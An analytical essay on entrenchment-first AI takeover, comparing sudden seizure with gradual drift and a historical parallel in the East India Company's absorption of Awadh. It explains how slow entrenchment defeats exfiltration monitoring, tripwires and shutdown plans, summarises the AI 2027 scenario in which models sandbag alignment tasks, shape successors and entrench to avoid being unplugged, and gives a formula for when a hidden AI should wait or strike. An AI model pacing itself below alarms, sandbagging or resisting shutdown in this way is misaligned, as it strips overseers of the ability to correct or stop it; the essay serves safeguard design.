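# Entrenchment-first AI takeover and the limits of safeguards against sudden seizure

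## Sudden seizure, slow entrenchment and how alarm-based safeguards work

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, hold effective control over the institutions that run a society, such as its government, armed forces and large companies. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines dominating humanity, through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to present-day philosophers and computer scientists. Most of that writing treats a takeover as an event with an identifiable date, in which a very capable system acts and people lose control.

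Many safeguards rely on developers spotting and responding to events such as a model copying itself out of a data centre, sabotaging its own shutdown or causing large-scale harm. This approach makes sense against a sudden seizure of power, but it is much less clear that it helps when an AI takes over because people gradually give it more authority.

### Two routes to control

A *sudden seizure* means taking control in one short, recognisable act or burst of acts, as army officers do in a coup. *Entrenchment* means becoming so embedded in how things run that removal is difficult or impossible. In an *entrenchment-first takeover*, entrenchment comes before any open seizure, which may never happen. A *misaligned* AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, may be behind either route, though some accounts of the slow route do not involve one.

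Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a historical precedent for both the sudden and the gradual route. The sudden one is Chile, where Salvador Allende's party took 44 percent of the vote in the March 1973 congressional elections, up from 36 percent in 1970. Six months later the army overthrew the government, and there was little Allende could do about it. For the gradual route Chin picks the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded within half an hour. Nobody lost control of anything for long, but the example is relevant because the move to high-frequency trading algorithms had taken years, and markets already depended on them by the time anyone had cause for alarm.

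Chin also distinguishes the two routes by their causes. In a sudden loss of control, one competent AI agent's capabilities lead directly to catastrophe, while a gradual loss involves many agents and feedback loops but no intent. Developers can guard against a sudden takeover by stopping early, for instance when a model comes close to automating AI research. They have little to stop early in the gradual case, because the hazard is a generally capable AI, which people want. This seems right, but it leaves out a case that matters a great deal for alarms, in which a single misaligned AI acts deliberately but slowly.

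### How control could go without a seizure

The best-known account of the slow route is Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who researches how to align AI with human intentions, sets aside the stereotype of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise, then describes two processes.

One of them, "going out with a whimper", needs no hostile AI. Machine learning makes institutions very good at improving whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce complaints and reported crime without necessarily preventing crime. Companies raise profits, and investors grow richer on paper while losing any real effect on the world. For a while, people notice the gap between the measures and what they want, and they patch it. Eventually the patching gets too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and the same kind of trial-and-error optimisation takes over that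 work too. There may then be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

The other process, "going out with a bang", adds systems that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, which is also a good way to gain influence, so a system that seeks influence can look the same in training as one that is trying to do the job. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker. These systems stay useful and harmless until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, and then their incentives change. Christiano expects these failures to come during a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster, when recovery is hardest.

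Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set aside influence-seekers and examine what keeps economies, cultures and states working tolerably well for people. Some of it is explicit control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Much of the rest is implicit, because these systems need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the officials can refuse orders. States that can live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues treat these rentier states as a small-scale preview. If AI does the work, these systems will no longer need people, which removes the incentive to look after them.

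Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one social system to hold another in check only shifts the problem. If a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, and the state would gain economic leverage over them when it needed them least. Companies that profit from automation also use their money to shape policy and opinion in favour of more automation. This drift doesn't require any AI to disobey, and it can go on "while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

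*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same point in terms of delegation. At the scale of humanity, control is the collective capacity to set and reset goals, and people can lose it as local handovers compound, even though many of those handovers are rational. A society that depends heavily on AI but can still reset its goals has not lost control in this sense.

People sometimes conflate Kasirzadeh's account with the others, but hers ends in collapse rather than in AI systems holding control. She contrasts a *decisive* hypothesis, on which existential risk from AI means abrupt large-scale events, with an *accumulative* one, on which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event brings an unrecoverable collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have each done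 damage that looked survivable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments that nobody trusts any more cannot organise a recovery. The point about timing still applies, because the alarming event comes after the capacity to deal with it has gone. Kasirzadeh also suggests why nobody would be tracking the total damage. Separate frameworks cover ethical, catastrophic and existential risks, and harms can build up in the gaps between them.

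These accounts combine two processes that need separate treatment. In paced entrenchment, a misaligned AI knows roughly what would set off an alarm and stays below that level. In drift, firms and ministries hand over work to AI because it saves money, and the handovers add up without anyone planning the result. Paced entrenchment requires an AI with hidden aims, a lot of patience, and some way of passing those aims to its successors, since developers replace their models every few months. If researchers catch it planning, they have a strong case for removing it. Drift requires none of these things and leaves no plan to uncover. An honest AI would describe the trend to anyone who asked, and every single handover can have a good business case.

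The two stories therefore face different objections. The question of why the AI does not simply strike applies to a patient schemer but not to a trend. The claim that well-aligned AI would solve the problem is a serious challenge to the drift story, but it does not answer the story about a misaligned AI because it assumes the misalignment away.

### The four links

An *alarm-based safeguard* stays idle until a defined event or threshold triggers it. To stop a takeover it needs four things to go right in order:

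1. A visible sign: the AI does something that people or monitoring software can observe.
2. A threshold: the observation crosses a line that someone drew beforehand between normal and alarming.
3. A decision: people with the authority to act choose to do so.
4. A response: what they do still works.

The safeguard works only if all four links hold. If each link holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the safeguard works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If each holds 70% of the time, it works about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Slow entrenchment can therefore make the safeguard fail most of the time by weakening all four links somewhat, without breaking any of them outright.

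Three common safeguards show how the links work in practice. *Exfiltration* is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to a place its developer does not control. A *tripwire* is a defined event or test result meant to trigger a response. A *shutdown plan* sets out how to switch off or withdraw an AI system when people judge it dangerous.

| Safeguard | Visible sign | Threshold | Decision | Response |
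|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration monitoring | Large amounts of data leaving the developer's network | More than normal work explains, or an unapproved destination | Security staff treat the transfer as theft and not as a glitch | Cut the connection before a full copy gets out |
| Tripwire | A test result, such as a model that can do most AI research unaided | The score or event that the developer's policy names | Executives accept the result and the delay it costs them | Hold back the model or stop training it |
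| Shutdown plan | Behaviour that looks dangerous to operators | Often a matter of judgement | Whoever holds the switch uses it, over the protests of users | Switch the system off and carry on without it |

Cutting a network connection causes little disruption, but switching off a system means losing whatever it was doing for people, and that loss grows with every task they give it.

### Where slow entrenchment breaks them

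The weakest part of exfiltration monitoring is the sign it relies on, which is theft. An AI that people keep giving access to has little to steal. Its reach still spreads into company software and government offices through contracts the developer arranges. This gain in influence is visible, and often announced in a press release, but it isn't an anomaly that would trigger an alarm.

The monitoring is still valuable because it closes off the fast route. But it does not remove a misaligned AI's motive, and an AI that knows about the monitoring has a reason to go slowly. *What failure looks like* makes the related point that people may not respond seriously to the overall risk until they get a clear warning shot. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them.

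The problem with tripwires is more often the threshold. Someone has to set it in advance, and every step of an entrenchment can stay below it. Suppose a ministry requires a review whenever an AI system takes over more than a tenth of a department's decisions within a year. If the system takes over eight percent of the decisions each year, no review ever happens, and after nine years it makes 72 percent of them. The threshold can also rise through *normalization*, the process by which people come to accept as the baseline something they once treated as a warning or a temporary reliance. A rule that compares this year with last year moves up with that baseline. An alarm that adds up small changes over time avoids part of this problem but produces more false alarms.

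Even if an alarm goes off, someone has to decide whether to act on it, and that decision is harder during slow entrenchment than during a coup. Christiano expects real disagreement among well-informed people about whether things are going badly at all, because most people are getting richer for a while and the forces at work resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that does slow AI down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. The officials making the decision may well be getting their briefings from the AI system in question.

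Shutdown plans depend most on the response to an alarm. Two quantities affect that response: *removal cost*, which is what people lose in money, time and function by taking a system out of use, and *fallback capacity*, which is the people, skills and alternative systems that can do the work without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that people can keep the ability to stop a system and still face strong pressure to leave it running, and that fallback systems and tested transitions reduce that pressure. It adds that delegation alone does not prove a loss of control, because people who keep real decision rights and a way to replace the system still have control, however much work they have handed over.

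Fallback capacity can disappear without anyone deciding to get rid of it. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, describes people no longer practising what the agents do for them, until something goes wrong and no human can fix it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. He argued that people would eventually be unable to roll the change back, because the AIs doing nearly everything in that world would not want them to. In the 2019 essay, military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. They panic and attempt a strong response, but nobody carries that out either.

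In a *disempowerment spiral*, a threat wears down the capacity to respond to it, which helps explain why the links tend to weaken together. For example, a gang can take over a city without defeating the police in battle, by frightening witnesses, bribing officers and acquiring a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet. Each success makes the next one easier. The threat can weaken three kinds of capacity. *Reasoning* capacity is the ability to notice the problem and work out what to do, which corresponds to the sign and the threshold. *Coordination* capacity is the ability to act together against the threat, which most serious decisions require. *Implementation* capacity is the ability to carry out the action, which corresponds to the response.

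An AI system that supplies analysis to officials, carries messages between them and runs the machinery already has access to all three, while a human conspiracy would have to gain access to each separately.

Spirals also have a point of no return, which usually comes well before the worst of the damage. A city may still have a mayor, a police force and regular elections some time after it has lost the ability to prosecute the gang. Similarly, a government could still have a shutdown plan after it has lost the ability to carry it out. If an organisation has not done something for years, it is difficult to tell whether it still can without trying.

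### AI 2027: entrenchment first, then a strike

The "race" ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the clearest detailed story of the mixed case, in which wide deployment comes before a sudden attack. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to do more and more of its AI research. By the summer of 2027, officials have agreed on an emergency system for shutting down any data centre where something suspicious turns up, mainly because they fear that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign power.

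Agent-4, the model that should cause concern, is misaligned but does not aim to escape. As long as it looks aligned, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility, including the job of designing its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 tries to make Agent-5 loyal to it, which is how the scenario deals with the problem of short model lifetimes.

The alarms then go off, contrary to the simplest version of the argument against them. In September 2027, monitoring by an older model shows that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as though it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using it. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the press, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and one American in five names AI as the country's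 most important problem. A joint committee of company and government representatives then hears both sides. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs go away.

The sign was there, but the threshold was vague, since "anything suspicious" is not a specific finding, and the decision narrowly went the wrong way. The response would still have worked at that stage. Agent-5 recognises this in December, when it rejects an open coup because the humans could probably still "pull the plug". It entrenches itself instead. It gives senior officials better advice than anyone else can, trades favours between them, and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. Its users come to feel that losing access to it would be like losing a laptop and a best friend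 at once.

In the scenario, December 2027 is the last month in which people have any plausible chance of control. The AI is released publicly in 2028, a military build-up follows, and robot production reaches a million a month by the end of that year. In 2029 the AI merges with the Chinese AI into a joint system called Consensus-1. According to a summary of this ending on the AI 2027 site, by the time of the robot build-up the AI has captured the government enough to make a shutdown very unlikely. The AI attacks with biological weapons in mid-2030, so an alarm designed to detect that attack would go off about two and a half years too late.

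Consensus-1 waits longer than a human plotter would, because every gain in power makes success more certain. Meanwhile, the public mistakenly grows more confident with each quiet week. Quiet weeks are evidence against an impulsive misaligned AI, which would have done something by now, but they do little to distinguish a patient misaligned AI from an aligned one, because both would produce them.

As a story, AI 2027 shows that the sequence is coherent, and it names the steps, which few earlier accounts did, but it does not show that the sequence is likely. It says openly that its account of what such capable systems would do is guesswork, comparable to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. It also has an alternative "slowdown" ending, which branches off at the same committee vote and in which people keep control. In this scenario, at least, the committee's decision fails first,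 and a more sensitive alarm would only have given the committee another memo to debate.

### If every AI serves its operator

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts this would hold if such alignment were solved and cost little extra.

The argument is roughly that the people who own capital and hold office today can keep what they have if each of them has a capable AI that faithfully represents their interests. They can ask whether a proposed way of running a company or a ministry would leave them powerless, get an honest answer, and choose something else if it would. This takes little public spirit or coordination, because shareholders already want to keep their shares and ministers their powers. Owners with such AIs can also copy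 any strategy that other actors use to gain influence. Bribery, lobbying and racing waste resources and move power from some people to others, but it is hard to see how they would move it away from people altogether.

Greenblatt concedes that power among humans could become extremely unequal, that some people might use AI to seize it from the rest, and that runaway industry might destroy most of the natural world. The argument also isn't conclusive, since in principle everyone could pursue power so wastefully that no human ends up with much. But Greenblatt sees no convincing story in which that happens.

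Defenders of the gradual account mostly dispute the picture of an AI that serves a person. Companies and ministries will deploy many of these systems, and an AI aligned with an institution will serve the institution's demands, as even chief executives and prime ministers do for much of the day. If someone asks it how to reform a government that is drifting out of human control, it may decline because it doesn't want to help destabilise the state. A board that takes a week to think will also be at a disadvantage if a rival's AI can simulate a board meeting in seconds. And good advice helps only those who ask for it and listen. Hugo Chávez, for example, imposed price controls in Venezuela even though he could have consulted any economist in the world about them.

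These replies show how things could go badly with aligned AI. They are less convincing on whether *no* humans would be left in charge, as the strong version of the drift story requires, and Greenblatt has the stronger argument on that point. A world in which a few hundred people own everything would be terrible, but it would not be an AI takeover.

The objection assumes, however, that each AI is aligned with its operator and will give an honest forecast even when it is unwelcome. Developers do not yet have a reliable way to check this. If the assumption fails for a widely used system, owners who rely on it for advice about their own position are worse off than owners with no adviser, and the objection no longer gives any reason to expect that paced entrenchment would be prevented.

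### Would a hidden AI do better to strike?

The other main objection is that the public does not trust AI, and an AI that visibly gathers power for years gives its opponents years to organise. Societies that ignore a hypothetical danger can react very strongly to a real one. Airport security was lax before September 2001, for example, and afterwards governments arguably did too much. An AI's great advantage over human institutions is its speed and unity of action, and a slow campaign gives up both. On this view, a misaligned AI should behave perfectly until it can win, and then win within a day. If so, defenders should worry about sudden seizure after all, and alarms deserve most of the effort.

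Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociological objection to the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. These scenarios contain plenty of feedback, but in Jedlička's reading all of it pushes towards disaster, and societies decline without serious opposition. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and fight. They react to expectations as well as facts, which is how a rumour of insolvency can bring down a sound bank. Jedlička therefore expects major conflict over AI to begin before the technology reaches the point that everyone fears, and expects the path to branch or reverse where the gradual accounts show a steady decline.

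This criticism of drift is fair, because a model that leaves out resistance will always predict disaster. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they reply that pressure on one system spills over into the others. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't justify leaving resistance out of the model.

Paced entrenchment makes sense only while waiting improves the AI's overall chance of success. Let q be the chance that a strike would succeed today, q′ the chance that it would succeed after one more month of entrenchment, and h the chance that people expose, replace or disable the AI during that month. Waiting is better if q′(1 − h) is greater than q. If a month raises the chance of a successful strike from 20 to 22 percent, waiting is better unless h is above about 9 percent. In these terms, the objection is that h is high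 and rises as the AI's power becomes visible. An AI also has reason to hurry if a rival is close behind it or its developer is about to retire it.

But h depends on what the AI's power looks like to people. People who distrust AI in general may still be fond of the particular system that does their accounts or finds their tumours, and that is the system somebody would have to switch off. While this kind of entrenchment raises q and lowers h, the AI has no reason to strike. Early on, the comparison hardly matters, because an AI that people can still unplug cannot win by striking. At that stage, entrenchment is a way to prepare a strike, as Agent-5's reasoning in the scenario shows, so the two strategies are no longer alternatives.

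Public reaction also does not guarantee that a takeover will be stopped. In AI 2027, the public reacts strongly, but the result is an oversight committee. *What failure looks like* also allows for populist pushes for reform, but predicts that most of them will be badly aimed. Both are assertions about politics, and Jedlička would be right to ask for evidence. But not all the mechanisms on Jedlička's own list favour the resistance. The list includes countermobilisation, lock-in and people's attachment to the systems they use, as well as mobilisation.

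## The East India Company in Awadh, 1765 to 1856

Awadh is one of the more complete historical cases for judging whether people would resist a slow loss of control. Awadh, which British records spell Oudh, was a rich province in northern India. Its governors, the *nawabs*, had made themselves independent of the declining Mughal empire in the early eighteenth century. The East India Company, a British trading corporation with its own army, defeated the nawab at the battle of Buxar in 1764 and left him on his throne. By 1765 it controlled neighbouring Bengal. For most of the next ninety years the nawab and his successors were the Company's allies and paid for its soldiers. In February 1856 the Company annexed their country without a fight.

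Historians call this arrangement a *subsidiary alliance*. An Indian ruler paid for Company troops based in his territory, and in later versions he also gave up dealing with other powers on his own. In Awadh it worked as a *ratchet*, a process in which each step is easier to take than to undo.

Awadh is not a pure case of entrenchment-first takeover, because it starts with a lost battle and the nawab never freely chose his protector. But the Company did not take the country after its victory. In 1765, Awadh still had most of its land, its own revenue and its own army, and it lost these gradually.

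### Protection for hire, 1765 to 1775

Under the peace treaty of August 1765 (eCampusOntario, *Treaty Text*), the nawab, Shuja-ud-Daula, agreed to pay 5 million rupees over thirteen months, let the Company trade duty-free, and leave Kora and part of Allahabad province to the Mughal emperor. Each side promised to help the other against attack, and the nawab would pay the extra cost of any Company troops he used. The Company would otherwise withdraw its troops, except for a garrison at Chunar and perhaps a guard for the emperor. These were good terms for the nawab, because refusing them would have meant fighting another war with a beaten army. According to Basu's *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801* (1943), the Company wanted a strong buffer between Bengal and the Marathas, its most serious rivals in northern India.

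Three years later the Company's commander-in-chief still feared that Shuja-ud-Daula would try to avenge Buxar. After long negotiations the nawab agreed to keep no more than 35,000 men, of whom only 10,000 could have English-style weapons and drill.

The treaty of 1773 was much more attractive. Shuja-ud-Daula bought back Kora and Allahabad for 50 lakh, gained the right to hire a Company brigade for 2.1 lakh a month, and accepted a *Resident*, a Company representative at his court. In 1774 he hired Company troops for a war against his neighbours, the Rohillas, and won. With the land he gained around this time, his revenue rose from 115 to 170 lakh a year, according to a chronicler cited by Basu. The Company billed him 40 lakh for the campaign, but its help must still have seemed a bargain when his income rose by almost half.

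Shuja-ud-Daula died in January 1775, still in debt to the Company. A majority of its council in Calcutta decided that the 1773 treaty had lapsed with his death, so his son Asaf-ud-Daula had to negotiate again. Under the new treaty, the Company would defend Awadh at all times against all enemies. In return, Asaf-ud-Daula permanently gave up Benares, Ghazipur and Chunar, which were worth about 23 lakh a year. The price of a brigade rose to 2.6 lakh a month, and one brigade was stationed permanently at Cawnpore.

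The new nawab, Asaf-ud-Daula, was 26, and his brother Saadat Ali had been trying to set himself up as an independent ruler at Bareilly. One chronicler describes Benares as the Company's reward for bringing the brother back. The treaty therefore offered Asaf-ud-Daula some safety from both his neighbours and his family. In return, he paid for a standing army that he did not command. Some people at the time objected. Basu thinks the treaty made the minister who negotiated it so unpopular that he was murdered the following year.

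### The temporary brigade

In 1777 the Company posted a second brigade, called the "temporary brigade", at Fatehgarh in Awadh. It cost 17.4 lakh a year, on top of 31.2 lakh for the first. Even Warren Hastings, the governor-general, thought the new force useless and extravagant.

Asaf-ud-Daula asked the Company to withdraw the brigade in 1779, and again in 1780–81. The Company agreed in September 1781 and carried out the other terms, but left the brigade where it was. Hastings promised again in 1784 to withdraw it, but gave way to his council when he returned to Calcutta. The Company's directors in London also wanted the brigade out, until the next governor-general, John Macpherson, persuaded them to keep it there. Macpherson refused the nawab's request in 1785, and Lord Cornwallis refused a request from the nawab's minister in 1787.

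By then the Company had a better argument than in 1779. Cornwallis pointed out that Awadh's own army could barely keep order at home, so withdrawing a brigade might invite an attack. This was true, but the alliance was a large part of the reason the army was so weak. With the Company guarding the frontier, the nawab's soldiers had little to do, and from about 1779 his minister spread most of them around the country under the revenue collectors. The collectors received a tax deduction for the soldiers they were supposed to keep, but they kept fewer and pocketed the difference, so Awadh lost both soldiers and revenue. In 1796 the Resident reported that the muskets were useless and that the men had become more bankers and landholders than soldiers.

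The debts made things worse. The Company's claims for 1781–82 alone came to about 71 lakh, roughly half of the Resident's estimate of the province's net revenue. Awadh could not pay in full, and the arrears grew from 32 lakh in September 1780 to 44 lakh a year later. By 1792 the nawab also owed private lenders more than 50 lakh at 36 to 48 percent annual interest.

The ruler of Awadh had no reliable way to check the Company's bill, because the Resident, the accountant at Lucknow and the accountant-general in Calcutta all kept different figures. His ministers once disputed a charge of 26 lakh for military stores, many of which they said had never arrived. They told the Resident that if he would not consider their claim, he might as well "take the country, since justice was out of the question".

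Cornwallis suggested that the nawab relieve the strain by disbanding more of his own irregular troops and using the savings to pay the Company's. This is probably the clearest example of the ratchet. Each round of payments used up some of the fallback capacity Awadh would have needed to stop paying.

In 1784 Awadh's ministers proposed a cheaper way to defend the frontier, using a line of forts, their own army and a single Company brigade, and Hastings approved. They had 3,000 efficient infantry who had formerly served under an English officer. These men cost 25,000 rupees a month, compared with 145,000 for the Fatehgarh brigade. When rumours of a Sikh invasion arrived in early 1785, the ministers ordered them to the frontier. The Company sent its own troops instead, and Macpherson then insisted that Awadh disband the 3,000. He argued that the Company would risk its own territory by leaving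 even part of the defence to the nawab. Basu regards the plan as Awadh's last effort to share in defending itself.

Basu attributes the army's decline to both the relationship with the Company and the character of the nawab, Asaf-ud-Daula. In 1796–97 the nawab's private expenses came to 74 lakh, more than he spent on his whole army, and his menagerie included over a thousand elephants. A more careful ruler could have kept up with the bills for longer. But the alliance shielded Asaf-ud-Daula from the usual penalties for ruling badly. Basu thinks that without the Company's protection, the Marathas or a strong subordinate would have ended his reign early.

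### The Resident at Lucknow

The Resident's influence came mainly from the Company's troops, the only effective army in Awadh. When the nawab wanted to use them, he sent the Resident what looked like an order. The Resident passed it on if it suited the Company, and wrote to Calcutta for instructions if he had doubts. In 1788 the Resident refused to send troops against a rebellious landholder, calling it an internal matter. Cornwallis then ruled that the troops could put down a serious rebellion, but only if the Resident, the commanding officer and the governor-general all agreed.

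The Company's official policy, which Parliament made law in 1784, was to stay out of the internal affairs of Indian states, and this slowed its interference in Awadh. George Cherry, who became Resident in 1794, met the nawab almost daily and drew up a plan to reform the army and the administration. He lost his post in 1796 for pushing it too hard. But less than a year later, the governor-general, John Shore, came to Lucknow and secured the dismissal of Jhao Lal, who led the party at court opposed to British influence.

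Asaf-ud-Daula died in September 1797. Shore first recognised his heir, Wazir Ali, then reopened the question of who Wazir Ali's father was and replaced him with Saadat Ali, the brother from Bareilly. Saadat Ali signed a treaty in February 1798, a few weeks after the Company had put him on the throne, so he was in no position to bargain. The treaty set a minimum of 10,000 men for the Company's force in Awadh and barred him from communicating with foreign powers except through the Company. He also handed over the fort of Allahabad, which Asaf-ud-Daula had refused to do in 1786 because it would disgrace him in the eyes of the neighbouring states.

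Choudhary (2021), in *Regional Patrias in the Eighteenth Century*, argues that the Residents deliberately undermined the nawabs by encouraging a second centre of government, and that they traded illegally and placed protégés at court. Abbott (2017), in *Household, Family, and State*, helps explain why the nawabs accepted so much of this. The nawabs and Company officials developed an idea of the state as the ruler's exclusive property, separate from the households of his mother and other relatives. In the short term this gave the nawabs more control over powerful members of the family, but it later helped the British argue that the state needed saving from the family. The Residency system extended well beyond Awadh, and Fisher's *Indirect Rule in India* (1991) follows it across the whole of India from 1760 to 1857.

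### Half the country, then the rest

Lord Wellesley became governor-general in 1798 and soon demanded that Saadat Ali replace most of his army with more Company troops. The stated reason was the danger of an Afghan invasion. Saadat Ali was already paying 76 lakh a year, or about £760,000, and the change would add nearly £500,000. He replied that he could not afford it. At one point he offered to abdicate, but rejected the treaty Wellesley drafted in response.

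Wellesley wanted land in any case, and he had troops at hand. In 1801 Saadat Ali gave in and ceded about half of Awadh to cover the cost of its defence permanently. The ceded districts brought in around £1.5 million a year, more than the enlarged subsidy. Saadat Ali kept his throne and half his country, both of which he might well have lost by refusing. He had seen how quickly the Company could replace a nawab.

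In another clause, which eventually mattered more, Saadat Ali promised to govern his remaining territory for the good of its people and to follow the advice of the Company's officers, so bad government became a breach of the treaty. Wellesley did not expect the promise to hold, and predicted that the Company would eventually take over the whole administration. Meanwhile, the Company's troops protected the ruler from his subjects, who could therefore do little about bad government. In 1834 the directors admitted that the Company's connection with Awadh had sheltered tyranny and made resistance hopeless.

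Awadh's rulers remained useful allies. One lent the Company £2 million around the time of its war with Nepal. In return he received the title of king, and the Company cleared half the debt by selling him a tract of unhealthy land at the foot of the hills.

The next treaty followed a disputed succession in July 1837. The Resident, John Low, secured the throne for the dead king's elderly uncle, who had promised to sign a new agreement. The papers in Qatar Digital Library's *Treaty between the East India Company and the King of Oudh* date the treaty to 11 September. It allowed the Company to put its own officers in charge of any misgoverned district and send the surplus revenue to the king. It also charged Awadh 16 lakh a year for a new force under British officers.

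London rejected the whole treaty, including the terms the king had signed for his own removal, partly because Awadh had already paid for its defence with the land it ceded in 1801. Nobody told the king that the treaty was void. The governor-general, Lord Auckland, told him only that he would not have to pay for the new force. A Resident was still citing the treaty as valid in 1853.

In 1847 Lord Hardinge, the governor-general, gave the new king of Awadh, Wajid Ali Shah, two years to reform. The deadline passed while the Company was busy with wars in Punjab and Burma. By 1855 successive Residents had compiled a long record of robbery, murder and extortion, and Lord Dalhousie decided to act on it.

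On 4 February 1856 the Resident, James Outram, gave King Wajid Ali Shah a treaty that would hand his government to the Company. The palace guards were unarmed when Outram arrived. The king said treaties were only for equals, placed his turban in Outram's hands and refused to sign. The Company annexed Awadh on 7 February. According to Mukherjee's *A study of a dying culture*, Awadh then had an area of 23,923 square miles, 5 million people and a revenue of £1.3 million.

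The Company justified the annexation by citing misgovernment, which seems to have been real. Low and another former Resident, William Sleeman, generally disliked annexing Indian states, but both wanted the Company to take over the administration of Awadh. Sleeman added that the revenue should go to Awadh's people and royal family, since otherwise nobody in India would believe the Company's motives, but Dalhousie took the revenue for the Company.

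Bird, in *Dacoitee in Excelsis* (1856), disputed the charge of misgovernment and compared the annexation to dacoity, or gang robbery. He had worked for the king after leaving the Company's service, so he was not a neutral witness. Henry Lawrence, a British official whom Abbott discusses, had argued in 1845 that the misrule became established because of the alliance. His explanation fits the earlier history better than either the Company's account or Bird's.

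### When Awadh could still have refused

| Treaty | Awadh's own forces | Company troops in Awadh | Likely price of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1765 | Beaten at Buxar | Leaving, apart from small garrisons | Another war, and probably the throne |
| 1773 | Up to 35,000, in good order | No permanent brigade | No hired brigade, and no Kora or Allahabad |
| 1775 | Mostly intact | One brigade | Facing a rival brother and the Marathas without an ally |
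| 1801 | Large but mostly ineffective | At least 10,000 | Deposition, or war with troops already inside the country |
| 1837 | About 70,000 irregulars | Regular regiments | A throne the king had just received |

Refusing would have been safest in 1773, but the nawab had no reason to refuse a treaty that brought him land and soldiers. The 1775 treaty was probably the last that a nawab could have refused and survived. Basu wonders whether the Company would have had to conquer Awadh to keep it from the Marathas if Asaf-ud-Daula had been as capable as his father and inclined to be hostile. The Company might have won such a war, but it would have had to fight openly against an army that still functioned. Barnett, in *North India Between Empires* (2021 edition), also presents eighteenth-century Awadh as a resilient regional power, which is some reason to think that its fate was still open.

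An alarm triggered by a treaty that took a large amount of land would have gone off in 1801, far too late. Tracking the yearly charge for Company troops would have given earlier warning, since the charge rose from nothing in 1772 to 31 lakh rupees in 1775, 49 lakh in 1777 and 76 lakh by about 1800. The simplest alarm would have been a departure date for the temporary brigade, with an agreement that Awadh would stop paying if the brigade stayed past it.

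Even that might have come too late. Asaf-ud-Daula noticed the problem and spent eight years asking for the brigade's removal, but he had no force that could make it leave. Of the four links in an alarm-based safeguard, the response failed. A useful alarm would have had to go off in about 1775, before his ministers let the army run down.

### How much of it was planned

Historians disagree about how far the Company intended any of this. *British Expansion in North India* (Fisher, 1981) quotes the Victorian historian J. R. Seeley, who thought the British had acquired their empire "in a fit of absence of mind". *Economic and Political Expansion* (Marshall, 1975) notes that older historians usually described the conquest as a defensive reaction to the French or to the Mughal collapse, and largely ignored the Company's commercial side.

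Hastings and the directors both wanted to withdraw the temporary brigade, so it doesn't seem to have been part of a long-term plan. It stayed largely because the Company was short of money and afraid to dismiss troops, and Awadh was paying for these. Those reasons were enough to keep it there year after year. Wellesley, by contrast, knew what he wanted and threatened force to get it. In the terms used earlier for AI takeover, the first thirty years look mostly like drift, and 1801 looks more like a seizure.

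The nawabs were not necessarily naive to trust the Company. Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior*, examined the negotiations before the Third Mysore War of 1790–92 and found that the Indian rulers who sided with the Company were not short-sighted. The 1784 Act limited the Company's scope for unprovoked military action, which presumably made the Company look like a safer partner. The nawabs were not among those rulers and faced different choices, but the same Act covered Awadh. Cornwallis largely respected it there, but it gave Saadat Ali very little protection once Wellesley was in office.

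### The uprising of 1857

Nobody in Awadh fought the annexation in February 1856, but by the summer of 1857 the province was in revolt. *Awadh in Revolt 1857-1858* (Mukherjee 1984) notes that historians agree the rebellion was fiercest and lasted longest there. The rebellion began with mutinies among the *sepoys*, the Company's Indian soldiers, many of whom had close ties to Awadh's villages. The mutinies quickly destroyed British authority, which depended on military stations scattered across the province. Large landholders and peasants then joined the revolt.

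Mukherjee traces the anger of Awadh's landholders and peasants mainly to the first British land-revenue settlement, of 1856–57, which took villages from the landholders and overtaxed the peasants. The two groups were used to cooperating, and now they had a common enemy in the British.

Although the rebellion failed and the British retook Lucknow in 1858, it showed that entrenchment had not made resistance impossible. The court could no longer resist, but other people could, and the Company had paid, armed and trained those who did the most damage at the start.

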